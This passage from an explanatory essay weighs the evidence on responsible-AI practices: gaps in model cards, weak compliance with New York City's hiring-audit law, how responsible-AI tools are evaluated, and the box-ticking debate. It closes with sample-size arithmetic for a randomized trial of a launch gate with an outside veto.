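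Model cards have similar gaps. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face for *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the training section most often and were much more likely to leave out limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Product builders therefore often find nothing about when a model fails. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads. This gives developers a commercial reason to write better cards, but more downloads don't show that people used the models more safely.

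New York City went further. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

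These numbers look bad, but they don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because it gives employers considerable freedom to judge whether a tool plays a large enough part in their decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is exempt or ignoring the law.

The same freedom makes the published audits less informative. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so a tool that selects 30% of men and 21% of women has a ratio of 0.7. An employer with that result could stop using the tool, which would be a success for the law, or decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing, and readers of the published audits would see neither case.

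Enforcement seems to have remained weak. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### What researchers test

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined how people evaluate checklists, workshop guides, documentation templates and software meant to make AI development more responsible. It covered 27 tools of different kinds, chosen from 243 and described in 37 publications. Most of the evaluations tested usability, meaning how easily people could use the tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool caused the change its designers wanted.

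A tool can be easy to use and still achieve nothing. In many evaluations, one person tried a tool alone, often with a public dataset and a task the researchers had invented. A developer might find it easy to document a dataset under those conditions, then return to work and not get a manager's permission to spend time on it. Farsight, the tool that alerts people building prototypes to possible harms, has so far been tested in much the same way.

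Berman and colleagues also question whether a tool should fit into a team's existing routine, as Madaio's practitioners wanted. If the routine is why teams overlook harms, a tool that never disrupts it may not help. A builder probably needs a tool that fits the routine in some ways and disrupts it in others. The invoice assistant's gate uses the team's existing release software, but it is meant to interrupt the routine whenever an approval is missing.

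The review covers a sample of tools found in late 2022 and chosen for variety rather than to represent the whole field, so it can't show what share of all tools lacks good evidence. It also predates most products built on today's language models. The studies from 2018 and 2019 are a poor guide to how many companies have a formal process now, because several large developers have since introduced reviews that can delay a launch. Their findings about motives are probably less dated. The Finnish students cared more about finishing on time and having a workable product than about ethics, and product teams still have deadlines and customers.

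### Box-ticking or grounds to object?

Critics say that people complete checklists and ethics reviews without thinking, and that companies use them to justify decisions they have already made or to persuade governments that no law is necessary.

The second charge against ethics guidelines is that they rarely influence decisions in AI development. Hagendorff (2019) compares 21 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and, when he asks whether they have such influence, answers "No, most often not." He argues that guidelines appeal to companies because nobody enforces them, and that they suggest to lawmakers that an industry can govern itself. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise, whereas software developers in many countries need no licence and bodies such as the ACM can't stop them from working.

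Defenders reply that a checklist makes a team discuss things it would otherwise skip, and gives junior staff grounds to object. Suppose a new engineer at the company building the invoice assistant is worried about an update. If updates have to pass a checklist before release, she can point to a failed test, and the founders have to explain why they want to go ahead. Without that requirement, she would have to persuade them that her worry is worth a delay.

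The evidence that people complete these exercises without thinking is fairly good. The students who fitted their conversations into RESOLVEDD afterwards did this, and the ICLR authors who changed only their wording may have too. The empty sections in model cards are weaker evidence, because a developer who leaves a section blank hasn't completed it.

Showing that a company uses a review as cover is much harder, because that depends on its motives. Hagendorff argues from incentives and doesn't test whether guidelines delayed any law. New York's published audits are consistent with employers hiding bad results, but also with employers abandoning bad tools. The closest evidence comes from ICLR, where researchers who dropped their concessions seem to have agreed to changes to get a paper accepted. But some may have thought the criticism mistaken and conceded the point to be polite.

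As for the reply, the Finnish teams discussed misuse and job losses, though they might have done so without RESOLVEDD. Stanford's researchers reported changes to their plans. The claim about junior staff has the least support. Practitioners in Madaio's study expected a checklist to help people who raise concerns, and Michigan's infection-control programme let colleagues stop a doctor who skipped a step. But none of the software studies measured whether employees objected more often or whether anyone listened.

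A builder can collect some of this evidence by recording every objection, who raised it and what changed as a result. If a year of completed checklists contains no objections, people are probably filling them in without thinking. The critics are right about a company that records forty objections in that time and changes nothing in response.

### Why outcome evidence is scarce

Serious incidents are rare in most products, so a study needs a large number of products to measure a change in them. Suppose researchers want to compare products whose builders use a review with products whose builders don't. Let p₁ be the share of products that have a serious incident in a year without the review, p₂ the share with it, and p̄ the average of the two. The number of products needed in each group is

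n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the review has no effect, in a test that looks for changes in either direction. Using 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

| Without the review | With the review | Products needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 82 |
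| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

The review halves the risk in every row, but the trial needs roughly ten times as many products when the incident is ten times rarer. Few organisations could recruit 870 AI products for a trial, and hardly any could recruit 9,400. If each company contributes several products, the trial needs even more, because products from the same company tend to have similar outcomes.

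Counting incidents is also a problem, because a good review may make staff better at noticing them. Suppose the review cuts the share of products with serious incidents from 10% to 5%. If companies without the review notice only half of their incidents and companies with it notice them all, both groups will report 5%, and the trial will find no benefit.

Berman and colleagues point out practical obstacles as well: software tools change while researchers study them, outsiders struggle to get access to developers at work, and the people who evaluate a tool are often the people who made it. But education researchers also work with changing rules and with pupils who move between classes, and they still run trials. The US Department of Education has a clearinghouse that judges the quality of their evidence.

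### A feasible trial

A trial becomes practical if it measures something common that the companies don't report themselves. The 200 companies in the earlier example all use the same bank's payment connection, so the bank could randomly choose 100 of them to adopt a one-page launch gate with an outside veto. The other 100 would carry on as usual for a year and then get the gate too.

After three months, hired testers spend two days with each product, trying to send money to an account that the client hasn't approved. The testers don't know which group a company belongs to. If they succeed against 40% of the products without a gate and 20% of those with one, the trial needs 82 companies in each group, so a few of those enrolled can drop out.

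The testers measure weaknesses, though, and the childbirth trial in India showed that better practice doesn't always reduce harm. Wrong payments in the bank's records can serve as a measure of harm. If each company makes three wrong payments a month, as the invoice assistant does, each group of 100 companies makes 300 a month. Over a year, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a fall of about a quarter, even if error rates varied considerably between companies.

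The researchers should announce both measures before the trial begins, so that they can't choose the more flattering one later. They should count every company in the group the bank assigned it to, even if it skipped the gate, to avoid the bias that affected the Dutch hospital's results. They should also record the gate's downsides, such as delays and good releases it blocked.

Adding a third group with the same checklist but no veto would help settle part of the box-ticking dispute, but it would also make the trial much larger. If testers succeeded against 30% of products with the checklist alone and 20% of products with both the checklist and the veto, the trial would need 294 companies in each group to detect the difference reliably. One bank probably couldn't recruit that many, but several banks could run the same trial and combine their results.
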